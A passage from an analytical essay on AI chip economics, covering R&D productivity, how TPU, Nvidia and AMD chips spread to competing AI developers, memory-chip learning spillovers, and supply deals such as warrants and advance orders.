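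Critics have attacked the way the paper measures research. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, a long critique by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, objects to the choice of inputs. This objection applies especially to Moore's law, because it is hard to say whose R&D to count. The blogger behind Nintil went back to Bloom et al.'s data and found that Intel dominated the total, so Intel might have become less productive while the rest of the industry had not. He therefore counted only TSMC and the equipment makers, leaving out every company that designs chips. Their spending rose about 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, and their effective research, adjusted for wages, rose 8-fold. He concluded that no plausible selection of firms gave constant productivity, and Bloom et al.'s finding for chips holds up well under this test.

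Another objection is to measuring progress in doublings. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* notes that chips had become about 32 million times as dense, so the latest doubling was a far larger step than one in 1970, and economists have no strong reason to expect it to take the same effort. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but a firm that wants to keep up the pace still has to pay for the extra research.

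Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) found in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that patents per unit of R&D have been rising across American firms, which suggests that ideas have not become scarcer. This is little evidence about chips in particular, because even a thousand patents may not be enough to double chip density.

The hardest criticism to answer is statistical. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, work with a standard equation for technological progress:

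growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *A*^(−*β*) × *I*^*λ*

Here *A* is the level of the technology, *I* is research effort and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *β* measures how much harder progress gets as the technology advances. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress at a given moment. If *λ* is 1, doubling research effort doubles the pace. If *λ* is below 1, doubling effort less than doubles the pace, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work or wait for the same results.

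When *A* and *I* both grow steadily, the data determine only the ratio of the two exponents, not their separate values. Erdil and colleagues tested this on the paper's figures for productivity in the whole American economy. Inputs and outputs moved together so closely that 67 years of data carried about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent years would have. They couldn't rule out a *λ* of zero, which would mean that the measured research had no effect, and they think similar criticism applies to the paper's other cases. A value of zero is hard to believe for chips, since making smaller transistors takes research, but any particular value of *λ* is still partly a guess.

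### Ten billion dollars, pooled or alone

Rough numbers are enough to show why a project would rather buy from the industry than compete with it. Suppose, for illustration, that *λ* is one half, so the pace of improvement is proportional to the square root of R&D spending, and that the world's chip firms spend $200 billion a year on R&D.

If a project adds $10 billion to this pool, total spending rises by 5 percent and the pace by about 2.5 percent (√1.05 ≈ 1.025). If it works alone with the same $10 billion, it has a twentieth of the pool's budget and reaches about 22 percent of the pool's pace (√0.05 ≈ 0.22). An exponent other than 1/2 would change these results a good deal.

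| Value of *λ* | $10 billion added to the pool | $10 billion alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pace rises 5% | 5% of the pool's pace |
| 0.5 | pace rises 2.5% | 22% of the pool's pace |
| 0.25 | pace rises 1.2% | 47% of the pool's pace |

A low exponent hurts the lone project less, because it means that much of the industry's spending is redundant, but the project still falls behind in every row. If the pool improves price-performance by 49 percent a year, a lone project at 22 percent of that pace improves it by about 9 percent. After five years the project's chips are 1.6 times as good as at the start, while chips bought from the industry are 7.3 times as good.

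This comparison even flatters the lone project, because it assumes that the project starts with all the industry's present knowledge and equipment.

A cleverer project would buy the industry's chips and keep its own additions private. In the most favourable case, spending $10 billion in secret would make its own chips improve the full 2.5 percent faster and nobody else's. After a year, its chips would be only about 1 percent better than its rivals'. With $50 billion, its chips would improve 12 percent faster, and its advantage would be about 5 percent after a year and roughly a quarter after five years. That advantage would be useful, but the same money spent on chips would in most cases buy a larger lead in compute.

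A company with a small research budget can make large improvements by building on other companies' work, as AMD did. Nintil compared AMD's processors with Intel's between 2016 and 2020 and found that AMD's became about six times as fast on one benchmark, while Intel's became 1.5 times as fast. According to the companies' annual reports, AMD's R&D spending roughly doubled over the same period, from about $1 billion to about $2 billion a year, while Intel spent about $13 billion a year. AMD has TSMC make its chips, while Intel made its own. The comparison is rough, and AMD started far behind, but AMD's own research clearly doesn't account for all of the improvement in its products.

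### When one firm finds a radically better design

The square-root rule assumes that progress is smooth. But one firm could find a design that the rest of the industry had neglected, as Yudkowsky thought Google had done with the TPU. The best-known attempts at such a design are Groq's inference chips, Cerebras's wafer-scale chips and the first TPU. Each was far ahead of the GPUs of its time on at least one measure.

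Groq, an American start-up, tried to solve the memory problem with a chip that has no HBM and keeps the model in SRAM, a very fast kind of memory on the processor itself. Caballo Compute's *InferBench*, an anonymous benchmark site, lists the chip's internal bandwidth as about 80 terabytes a second, ten times the B200's. But the chip holds only about 230 megabytes, so the 70-gigabyte model described earlier would need about 300 of them, while it would fit on a single B200 with room to spare. Customers get very fast answers but pay for many chips. This idea also spread to another firm. In December 2025, Groq announced that Nvidia had licensed its inference technology on non-exclusive terms and was hiring Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross.

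Cerebras went further by making a single chip from each wafer, the disc of silicon that normally yields dozens of separate processors. Its third-generation chip, released in 2024, covers about 460 square centimetres. By the company's specifications, it has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory with a bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes a second, more than 2,600 times the B200's.

That ratio compares a whole wafer with a single package. The same area of silicon would make the processors for a little under thirty B200s. The wafer has roughly ninety times the bandwidth of those B200s combined and less than a hundredth of their memory. So Cerebras is much faster than GPUs at answering a single user, and has been for several generations, but GPUs remain the usual choice for training large models. Cerebras also depends on TSMC for its wafers and sells computing to competing developers, including Mistral and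 OpenAI.

The first TPU is a harder case for the argument, because Google developed AI itself and kept the chip for its own use. Google began running TPUs in its data centres in 2015. In 2017, a team of its engineers led by Norman Jouppi reported that the chip ran trained models 15 to 30 times as fast as the server processors and GPUs of its time, with 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. These gains are far larger than any in the pool example.

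Google's large speed advantage in running models lasted about two years and did not leave other developers behind. The first TPU could not train models, and the GPU in the comparison was an old design without fast 8-bit arithmetic. In 2017 Nvidia announced the V100, which had tensor cores, reached a higher peak speed than the TPU on more precise numbers, and could also train models. OpenAI later trained GPT-3 on V100s.

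Google's cost advantage has lasted much longer. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025 a dollar spent on the TPU v6e, a later model, bought 5.9 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100, and 2.5 times as much as one spent on Nvidia's newer GB300. These figures compare what Google pays its manufacturing partners with what Nvidia charges its customers. If Nvidia's chips cost a quarter of their price to make, as its overall margin suggests, the GB300 delivers more performance per dollar of production cost than the TPU v6e. Google's advantage therefore comes more from avoiding Nvidia's profit margin than from a better design. It is still far larger than the 5 percent a year that a secret $50 billion research programme would bring. Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun to sell TPUs to outside customers, who will pay a margin that Google does not.

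## How improvements reach competing developers

Diffusion, the spread of an improvement from its first user to others, can involve the chip or the knowledge needed to make it. The knowledge spreads much more slowly, because even an experienced company needs years to learn to make a leading chip. But a developer that wants to keep up with its rivals only needs to buy the chips, which takes money and a place in the supplier's delivery schedule. Google's outside customers, for example, can use its TPUs without knowing how to design or manufacture one.

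Developers either buy chips or rent them from cloud companies. A developer that buys machines must also find a building and electricity for them. Renting is usually quicker because the cloud company has already installed the machines, and it can even let a developer use a competitor's chips. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, rents Nvidia GPUs to Anthropic under agreements worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, UA.News reports in *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Second Thoughts argues in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) that xAI had fallen so far behind that it couldn't use its Colossus 1 data centre and was handing it to Anthropic.

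Manufacturing improvements reach several chip designers at once because TSMC makes AI chips for Nvidia, AMD and Google. ASML likewise sells its scanners to TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Factories can also switch to new designs fairly easily, which Second Thoughts gives as one reason the supply of AI chips could grow so fast after 2022.

### Why a chip designer sells to many buyers

Designing a chip costs a great deal, but making each one costs little. Suppose a chip costs $2 billion to design and $7,500 to make, and sells for $30,000. The ratio of production cost to price is roughly Nvidia's, and the other numbers are illustrative.

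| Chips made | Design cost per chip | Total cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $40,000 | $47,500 |
| 200,000 | $10,000 | $17,500 |
| 1,000,000 | $2,000 | $9,500 |

The designer loses money until it has sold about 89,000 chips. After that, each additional chip earns $22,500 in profit, whoever buys it. A developer that wanted to be the only customer would have to compensate the designer for all the sales it gave up. For Nvidia, that would mean replacing most of its operating income, which now runs at about $310 billion a year.

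Revenue from selling an improvement also helps pay for the next one. Robin Hanson pointed out on his blog Overcoming Bias in 2014 that a project which isolates itself stops others from building on its work but loses that revenue. Hanson was writing mainly about software, but the point is stronger for chips because a designer has to pay for an expensive new generation every year or two.

Relying on one customer is also dangerous, since that customer can demand lower prices, switch to another supplier or run out of money. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Nvidia's chief executive wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI had committed to spending roughly $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030. OpenAI also uses chips from AMD, Amazon and Cerebras, and has its own chip coming from Broadcom.

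Broadcom, Google's partner on TPUs, has good reason to look for other developers to supply because it has taken a large financial risk on Anthropic. Under a $63 billion deal, banks and investors will finance a new company that buys Broadcom's equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for too little, Broadcom must cover part of the loss, up to about $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

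### How long Nvidia's chips took to arrive

The companies' announcements give a rough measure of the delay for Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and GB200.

| | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia announces the chip | March 2022 | March 2024 |
| First volume deliveries | October 2022 | November 2024 to January 2025 |
| Reported use by developers | Inflection, June 2023; Meta, March 2024; xAI, September 2024 | Cohere, IBM and Mistral, April 2025; OpenAI and xAI, July 2025 |

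Seven months passed between the announcement of the H100 and the first deliveries. Blackwell took eight to ten months, partly because Nvidia had to change the mask, the pattern that prints the circuits, to get more working chips from each wafer.

The bottom row is less exact because it records when a developer or its supplier reported running the chips in large numbers, and some developers started using them earlier. OpenAI, for example, showed one of the first B200 test systems in October 2024, nine months before it reported training on GB200s in its new Texas data centre.

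The H100 dates span 15 months, but xAI did not announce its existence until July 2023, so its late date is weak evidence about Nvidia's willingness to sell to it. The Blackwell dates span only three months. Cohere and Mistral, which are much smaller than OpenAI, were using Blackwell chips by April 2025. They rented their machines from CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI.

A developer that gets new chips three months late loses relatively little compute. Suppose two developers spend the same amount on chips every month for a year. One buys GB200s throughout, while the other has to buy H100s for the first three months. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on GB200s buys 1.76 times as much performance as one spent on H100s. If a month's spending on H100s buys one unit of compute, the first developer ends the year with 12 × 1.76 = 21.1 units and the second with 3 + (9 × 1.76)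 = 18.8. The first bought 12 percent more compute that year, and its lead in total compute is smaller if both already owned similar numbers of chips.

Old chips also remain useful. Second Thoughts reports that H100 rental prices had been falling for years but began to rise sharply in 2026, because there was enough demand to use every available chip, old or new. A developer waiting for the latest generation can therefore do useful work on older chips, though it may have to pay more for them.

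These dates cover well-funded companies that had a reason to publicise their hardware. Smaller firms and universities may wait much longer. But the leading developers got each Nvidia generation within months of one another, so premise 3 holds fairly well for them.

### How Google came to supply its rivals

Google is a harder test of the argument than Nvidia, because Google competes with the developers it supplies. It used TPUs only for its own services from 2015 and began renting them to cloud customers in 2018. For years the outside business was small compared with Nvidia's. OpenAI started renting TPUs in 2025, but soon made a new deal with Nvidia and said it had no current plans to use TPUs, according to Parekh.

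In the first very large agreement, in October 2025, Google promised Anthropic access to as many as a million TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of computing power. Bloomberg's *Google’s TPU Chips Find an AI Sweet Spot Decade After Debut* (2025) valued the deal in the tens of billions of dollars. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" more, starting in 2027.

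Reports differ on the size of this second agreement. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts it at five gigawatts. A Broadcom filing reported by Tom's Hardware gives 3.5 gigawatts, on top of the one gigawatt due in 2026, and states that the expansion depends on Anthropic's commercial performance. Broadcom's figure is better to use because Broadcom is a party to the deal.

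Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing in October 2026 disclosed the cost of these plans. Parekh counts about $400 billion of commitments linked to TPUs, roughly half of Anthropic's total for computing. Only $161.2 billion of this is for leases of TPU systems. Another $114.5 billion goes to Google Cloud for TPUs and other services in unknown proportions, and the remaining $125 billion to $150 billion is what Anthropic estimates it could spend between 2028 and 2031. The lease figure is plausible for 3.5 gigawatts, which would cost $175 billion at the industry estimate of about $50 billion per gigawatt quoted by TechInformed.

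In July, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reported that Google had started selling TPUs as well as renting them out. In October, Oracle announced that its cloud would offer Google's newest chips, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference, from 2027. *OpenAI wants to buy AI chips from Google to reduce its reliance* (Kitson, 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI also planned to buy TPUs, on undisclosed terms. OpenAI had also advertised for an engineer to lead work on adapting its best models to TPUs.

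Google had nearly 100 TPU customers by November, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Challenges Nvidia With Two New Specialised TPU Systems* (2026). Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence expect TPU sales to grow from $12 billion in 2026 to more than $135 billion in 2028, not counting rentals through Google's cloud. The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* reports that customers have already contracted for all of Google's available TPUs.

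The chips on offer include Google's best, the 8t and 8i. Google introduced them in April 2026, and Oracle's customers will get them at least eight months later. That delay is longer than the gap between developers for Blackwell but shorter than a full generation. Google DeepMind also has the advantage of having helped to design TPUs from early on, while outside customers have only recently begun to influence them.

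Google's stated reasons are mostly about demand. The company told reporters that it balances customers' needs against its long-term investment in research. Amin Vahdat, its head of chips, says specialised versions of the TPU give customers more value than a single chip for everyone would.

Analysts pay more attention to the sales opportunity and the income. Nvidia cannot make enough chips to meet demand, which leaves room for other sellers, and Google's TPUs cost about 30 percent less than Nvidia's GPUs for competitive performance, according to Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence. In the third quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's operating income rose to $11.1 billion from $3.6 billion a year earlier, and the company said TPU sales contributed meaningfully to the cloud business's growth. Its parent, Alphabet, spent $51.4 billion on capital investment in the same quarter, and income from TPUs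 could help cover such spending.

Google also profits when Anthropic does well. The Hindustan Times article *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* describes how Google and Amazon both invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. If Google refused to supply Anthropic, it would hurt its own investment.

This leaves some of Google's own researchers short of computing power. Andrew Dai, a researcher in its AI laboratory, left after concluding that he could not get enough of it to build models that understand images better. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026) reports that some of his colleagues also feel they lose out to paying customers. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, says that Google DeepMind gets the resources it needs for frontier models, which suggests that the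 shortage mainly affects more speculative research.

Google is therefore selling to rivals during a shortage, when its own researchers could use every chip it delivers. This is much stronger evidence for premise 2 than sales of surplus chips would be. But it does not show that Google would keep selling if it thought a few more months of exclusive use would give it a decisive lead.

### Moving software from one chip to another

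A better chip is of little use to a developer whose software won't run on it. Programmers usually write AI models in a framework, a library of ready-made operations, which passes the work to low-level code for a particular chip. Nvidia has been building this code on its CUDA platform since 2007. Most researchers use PyTorch, a framework from Meta that works well with CUDA, while Google wrote its TPU software mainly for its own framework, JAX. A developer switching to TPUs might have to rewrite much of its code.

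This obstacle only slows down improvements from companies other than Nvidia, since nearly every developer can already run Nvidia's chips. Meta's research teams used Google's TPUs from 2020 to 2023 through an early bridge to PyTorch, but Meta then cancelled the contracts because it did not want to move to JAX.

The obstacle has since shrunk. Google and Meta have developed TorchTPU, which lets most PyTorch models run on TPUs without rewriting, and Meta now uses it to serve models to its users, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Amazon announced similar software for its Trainium chips the day before. In one test on a large open model, 16 TPUs produced more than 700 tokens a second for a single user, while 16 of Nvidia's GB200s produced 452. The start-up that ran the test had helped Google write the software and used a specially tuned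 setup for the TPUs, so the comparison probably favors them. The result is still good evidence that PyTorch users no longer have to accept poor performance on Google's hardware.

Anthropic has gone furthest in using several kinds of chip. In October 2025, it described a strategy built on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs, and the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* also lists AMD's GPUs. Anthropic wrote its own software to distribute work among the different chips. The company says this lets it match each job to the most suitable chip, lowers its costs and makes it less dependent on any one supplier.

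Whether a developer can afford to move its software from Nvidia's chips to TPUs depends on its size. If TPUs do the same work for 30 percent less, a developer that spends $10 billion a year on Nvidia's chips could save $3 billion by switching, enough to pay thousands of engineers to move its software. A developer that spends $10 million would save $3 million, which might pay for a handful of engineers. Software lock-in therefore holds back small developers more than the few large ones that could plausibly get far ahead.

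Even rich customers take time to adopt new chips. Jump Trading, a financial firm, tried out TPUs for several years before signing a larger contract, and it still trains mainly on Nvidia's chips. Lenders also see a difference between TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that TPUs would be harder to lease to someone else if the first customer stopped paying, because fewer companies can use them.

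### How chip designers learn from one another

Design knowledge often spreads when engineers change jobs. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have hired TPU veterans for their own chip projects. Two other former TPU engineers co-founded Tenspresso, a start-up whose first chip will do the same job as one of Google's newest. The chip's design is at least a year from completion. Jonathan Ross worked on the first TPU at Google before he founded Groq, and Nvidia now sells inference chips that use Groq's technology.

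Published research is available to everyone at once. In 2017 Norman Jouppi's team at Google reported the first TPU's speed and described its central part, a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers that passes numbers from one cell to the next. Companies sometimes publish designs together so that software will work on all their chips. In 2023 AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm released a common standard for short number formats, including 4-bit ones. Nvidia announced Blackwell, which has 4-bit arithmetic, in March 2024, and AMD released chips with the same feature in June 2025.

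A designer can also copy a feature after seeing it work in a rival's product, although outsiders can rarely tell whether this has happened. Nvidia announced its tensor cores a month after Google published the TPU paper. Google calls chip design a multi-year process, so Nvidia must have started well before the paper. It may have taken the idea from earlier news of the TPU, or its engineers may have noticed independently that AI models consist mostly of matrix multiplication.

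Long design times also protect whoever has a new idea first. A rival chip designer that sees a good feature in a finished chip may need two or three years to produce its own version, much longer than a developer needs to buy the original.

### What memory makers learned from their rivals

Manufacturing knowledge is harder to copy than a circuit, because much of it comes from practice. When a factory starts making a new memory chip, as much as 90 percent of its output may be defective. With experience, it can bring this below 10 percent. Economists call such gains learning by doing.

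*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) is the best-known measurement of how far these gains spread. It uses quarterly prices and shipments for DRAM chips from 1974 to 1992, covering 32 firms and seven generations of chip.

Firms keep their production costs secret, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them. In their model, each firm chooses how much to produce in the knowledge that extra output lowers the market price. This gives

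cost = price × (1 − market share / 1.8)

The 1.8 means that buyers purchase 1.8 percent less when the price rises by 1 percent. If a chip sells for $10 and a firm has 18 percent of the market, its implied cost is $9. (This is the cost of making one more chip, minus the future savings that come from the added experience.)

They then asked what kind of experience best explained the fall in costs:

experience = own output + *α* × output of other domestic firms + *γ* × output of foreign firms

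*α* and *γ* measure how much a firm learns from a chip made by another firm compared with one it makes itself, where zero means nothing and one means just as much. The estimates averaged 0.28 for *α* and 0.32 for *γ*, so a firm learned a little over three times as much from making one more chip itself as from one more chip made by another firm. Each doubling of experience cut costs by about 20 percent.

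Rivals still contributed a great deal to a firm's experience, because together they made many more chips. If a firm has made 10 million chips, other domestic firms 10 million and foreign firms 30 million, the firm's experience is 10 + 2.8 + 9.6 = 22.4 million chips, more than half of it from competitors.

Firms learned about as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones, although people at the time thought that Japanese companies kept their knowledge within Japan. Experience with one generation of chips helped little with the next, showing a clear benefit in only two of seven cases. Seven firms entered the market for 64-kilobit chips without having made the previous generation.

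Later research supports some of these results more than others. In *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, Gruber (1998) studied another kind of memory chip and also found that firms learned mostly from their own experience, but significantly from other firms at home and abroad. However, he found that experience carried over from each generation of chips to the next, which would make an early leader harder to catch. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later study of DRAM makers, found smaller learning effects after accounting for firms that make several products at once.

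The original estimates also have weaknesses. When Irwin and Klenow allowed for a steady trend over time, the average learning rate barely changed, but the rate for 1-megabit chips fell from 18 percent to 1 percent. They could not tell whether knowledge spread through joint ventures, job changes or conversations between engineers. They also left out companies such as IBM that made memory only for their own use, which are the closest parallel to an AI developer with a private chip.

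Modern accelerators are much more complicated than 1980s memory chips, so the three-to-one ratio is at best a rough guide to them. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that part of what engineers learn is specific to the place where they develop a process, so a firm loses that knowledge when it moves the process to another factory. TSMC probably keeps most of what it learns, which helps explain why other foundries struggle to catch up. But TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, AMD and Google, so its lead over other foundries doesn't put any one AI developer ahead of the rest.

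## How a developer can get chips its rivals cannot

Chip companies usually take orders a year or more ahead, agree on prices and decide which customers to supply first, rather than selling to whoever offers the most on the day. When orders exceed output, some customers have to wait for chips that are on general sale, even if they would pay more.

In August 2026, customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's business would double in the fiscal year ending in January 2028, according to NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Nvidia expected to grow only about 70 percent because it could not get enough parts, and it expected the shortage to last at least until the end of that year. By November it had raised its growth forecast to 75 percent, Tom's Hardware reports. At that rate, Nvidia would meet about 88 percent of demand (1.75 / 2) if customers still want the same amount.

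Even a 12 percent shortage can leave a developer with none of the chips it ordered, depending on how the supplier allocates them. Suppose ten developers place equal orders and the supplier can fill 88 percent of the total. If it shares the chips equally, each developer gets 88 percent of its order and nobody gains on anyone else. If it fills the orders in the sequence they were signed, the first eight developers get everything, the ninth gets 80 percent and the tenth gets nothing.

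Early customers may also pay less. Nvidia is absorbing the higher cost of memory to honour the prices on existing orders, and it plans to charge more from fiscal 2028. TSMC may also charge chip designers more for later orders. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relays a report, which TSMC has not confirmed, that customers who want more than their original allocation may have to pay premiums that raise some costs by up to 25 percent. (CoWoS is TSMC's main form of advanced packaging.) Production makes up only about a quarter of what Nvidia charges, so Nvidia could cover a 25 percent rise in all its production costs by charging about 6 percent more. For a late customer, that increase would be a much smaller problem than going without chips.

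A developer can secure chips for itself without denying them to its rivals. A supplier that has promised OpenAI a million chips can still sell Anthropic the next million, unless it has also promised not to serve Anthropic. In a shortage, though, reserving chips for OpenAI leaves fewer for Anthropic even without such a promise.

### Ordering years ahead

OpenAI has made some of the largest advance commitments. In 2025 Nvidia announced a partnership to deploy systems for OpenAI that use at least 10 gigawatts of electricity. By August 2026, OpenAI's existing and planned commitments came to about 12 gigawatts. Nvidia earns roughly $40 billion per gigawatt from its newest generation, Vera Rubin, so 12 gigawatts could be worth $480 billion. Spread evenly over the four years to 2030, that is $120 billion a year, or about 16 percent of the roughly $740 billion Nvidia expects to sell in fiscal 2028.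 That would be a very large order for one customer, but it would leave more than four fifths of Nvidia's output for others.

OpenAI does not have to pay for all of this up front. AI developers are growing faster than their credit allows, so Nvidia guarantees some of their obligations. At a campus in Ohio, it has guaranteed obligations on the land, power supply and building shells for about 4.25 gigawatts of computing, which OpenAI will lease for 20 years. The guarantee could cost Nvidia up to $105 billion if OpenAI stopped paying. It takes effect building by building, starting in fiscal 2029, and Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees by mid-November, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026).

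The Ohio agreement contains an exclusivity term. Nvidia's finance chief said on an August call that the campus will host only Nvidia's equipment, with limited exceptions, according to Jon Peddie Research. This shuts AMD and other chip designers out of the site, but it does not stop Nvidia from selling to OpenAI's competitors. On the same call, Nvidia announced that Amazon's cloud would install 2 million more of its GPUs by mid-2028, and that it would support the credit of another frontier developer for nearly 2 gigawatts. OpenAI can also use other companies' chips elsewhere. In November it agreed to rent 457 megawatts of AMD-based capacity for six years from the cloud company TensorWave (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*).

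OpenAI therefore secured its own supply without any contract that stopped Nvidia from selling chips to others. Ordering early may still have given it a substantial lead for a while. In the spring of 2026, Second Thoughts cited an estimate that OpenAI had contracted for twice as much future data-centre capacity as Anthropic. Anthropic has since disclosed almost $900 billion of data-centre commitments, so the gap may be much smaller now.

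### Reserving factories and memory

A chip designer can also go further up the supply chain and reserve the parts and manufacturing capacity that every accelerator needs. Nvidia's commitments to buy these rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. The latest increase was mainly for several years' supply of memory. Nvidia expects to take $69 billion of the total by January 2027, $203 billion in fiscal 2028, $92 billion in fiscal 2029 and the rest later.

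The figure for fiscal 2028 suggests that Nvidia has already contracted for nearly all the supply it will need that year, which has not yet begun. If Nvidia sells $740 billion of products at its forecast gross margin of 72 to 73 percent, they will cost about $204 billion to produce, which is close to that figure. The comparison is approximate because parts bought in one year can go into products sold in the next.

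Some of this money pays for new capacity. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* lists an agreement of nearly $3 billion with the packaging firm Amkor. It also reports that Kinsus, which makes the boards that chips are mounted on, will expand the capacity it sets aside for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its present size. Nvidia may also offer suppliers prepayments to help them build faster. Capacity that would not otherwise exist takes nothing from competitors. But new memory factories take years to build, so for now much of the memory Nvidia reserves must come out of other buyers' supply.

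Most of the buyers who lose out are other chip designers. The memory Nvidia reserves goes into accelerators it sells to cloud companies and AI developers of all kinds. A developer that uses Nvidia's chips benefits from these reservations along with its rivals, but one that wants to build its own chip has to find memory and packaging elsewhere.

TSMC's capacity is similarly hard to get. In July its chief executive, C.C. Wei, called its packaging capacity "extremely tight", in the words of *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026). *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who say Nvidia and Apple take the largest part of TSMC's most advanced manufacturing and packaging. But the largest customers evidently cannot keep everyone else out, even during a shortage. Amazon's chip-design unit, Annapurna, has recently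 obtained more capacity on one of TSMC's leading processes. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of TSMC's packaging to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall.

An AI developer could try to reserve parts directly, and OpenAI has taken a step in this direction. In October 2025 it announced letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix, under which the two companies would aim to make memory for OpenAI's data centres at a rate of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. Press reports put this at about 40 percent of world DRAM output at the time. A purchase that large could deny memory to competitors even without an exclusivity clause. But the letters are not orders, and Samsung and SK Hynix have continued to sell to others, including Nvidia under its new multi-year agreements.

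### Shares in exchange for orders

AMD attracts large customers by offering them part of the company. In October 2025 it agreed to supply OpenAI with up to 6 gigawatts of AI chips and gave it a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price. OpenAI's warrant covers up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. In February 2026 Meta signed a similar agreement for another 6 gigawatts. The shares become available in batches as the customer buys chips and AMD's share price passes certain levels. (Reports conflict on whether Meta's warrant has a share-price condition. Business Standard's *AMD's OpenAI, Meta chip deals trigger $1 billion quarterly charge* reports that it has none, but Realtid's *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* cites AMD's own announcement that the last batch requires a price of $600.)

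finanzen.at's *AMD Has Promised OpenAI and Meta Up to 320 Million Shares* (2026) valued the two companies' warrants together at about $197 billion in early October, when AMD's shares traded at around $616. Meta's half would be worth about $99 billion, which is more than the chips it agreed to buy would cost (up to $60 billion). By November the share price had fallen to around $540, which still made Meta's half worth $86 billion. Meta gets all the shares only if it completes its purchases, and part of AMD's share price reflects these deals. Still, after counting the shares, a developer without a warrant pays far more for the same AMD chips, which weakens the claim in premise 3 that rivals pay about the same price.

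AMD has not denied its chips to anyone in return. In July it agreed to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of chips and to invest up to $5 billion in the company (Lilly, 2026, *AMD And Anthropic Strike Huge 2-Gigawatt MI450 Chip Deal*). AMD now has agreements to supply up to 14 gigawatts in total to three competing companies. If OpenAI collected all its shares, it would own about 8 percent of AMD and profit from AMD's sales to Anthropic.

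Other chip firms have made comparable offers. Cerebras granted OpenAI warrants tied to a $20 billion commitment, and Qualcomm gave Amazon warrants in a $60 billion deal. Marvell's warrants let Google buy a stake worth up to $12.2 billion.

Nvidia invests in its customers instead. Fortune (2026) reports that it has put nearly $50 billion into frontier AI developers. Nvidia expects about a quarter of its business in the coming year to come from developers that rely on its financial support. It could steer scarce chips towards the developer in which it has the largest stake, and outsiders would struggle to detect this because neither side publishes a full record of deliveries. But Nvidia has invested in several developers, so favouring one would reduce the value of its stakes in the others.

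### Designing a chip for private use

A developer that designs its own chip can keep it from rivals without relying on a supplier's promise, but most in-house chips have outside users. Amazon, which designs the Trainium accelerator, said in October 2025 that it had built a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium chips for Anthropic. It expected Anthropic to be using more than a million by the end of that year. Anthropic secured a very large supply, but OpenAI also uses Amazon's chips.

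OpenAI's chip with Broadcom comes closer to excluding rivals entirely. The two companies announced in October 2025 that they would deploy 10 gigawatts of accelerators designed by OpenAI, starting in the second half of 2026 and finishing by the end of 2029. If OpenAI uses the chip only for itself, competitors cannot buy it. This would put OpenAI ahead only if the chip is better or cheaper than what competitors can get elsewhere. Broadcom also helps supply two of those competitors, Google and Anthropic, through its work on TPUs.

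The easiest way for such a chip to be cheaper is to avoid Nvidia's profit. Let *s* be the accelerators' share of a data centre's cost and *m* the seller's gross margin. Removing the margin reduces the total cost to

relative cost = 1 − (*s* × *m*)

If accelerators make up half the cost and carry a 75 percent margin, the relative cost is 1 − (0.5 × 0.75) = 0.625. The developer pays $62.50 for a data centre that would have cost $100, so each dollar buys 1.6 times as much compute.

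This is the best case, because a partner such as Broadcom adds its own margin and the chip may be slower than Nvidia's. The table is based on the assumptions that a partner charges twice the cost of production and that a chip 20 percent slower needs a correspondingly larger data centre.

| Source of the chips | Cost of the same compute | Compute per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $100 | 1.00 |
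| In-house, no margin | $62.50 | 1.60 |
| In-house, no margin, 20% slower | $78.10 | 1.28 |
| In-house, partner's margin | $75.00 | 1.33 |
| In-house, partner's margin, 20% slower | $93.80 | 1.07 |

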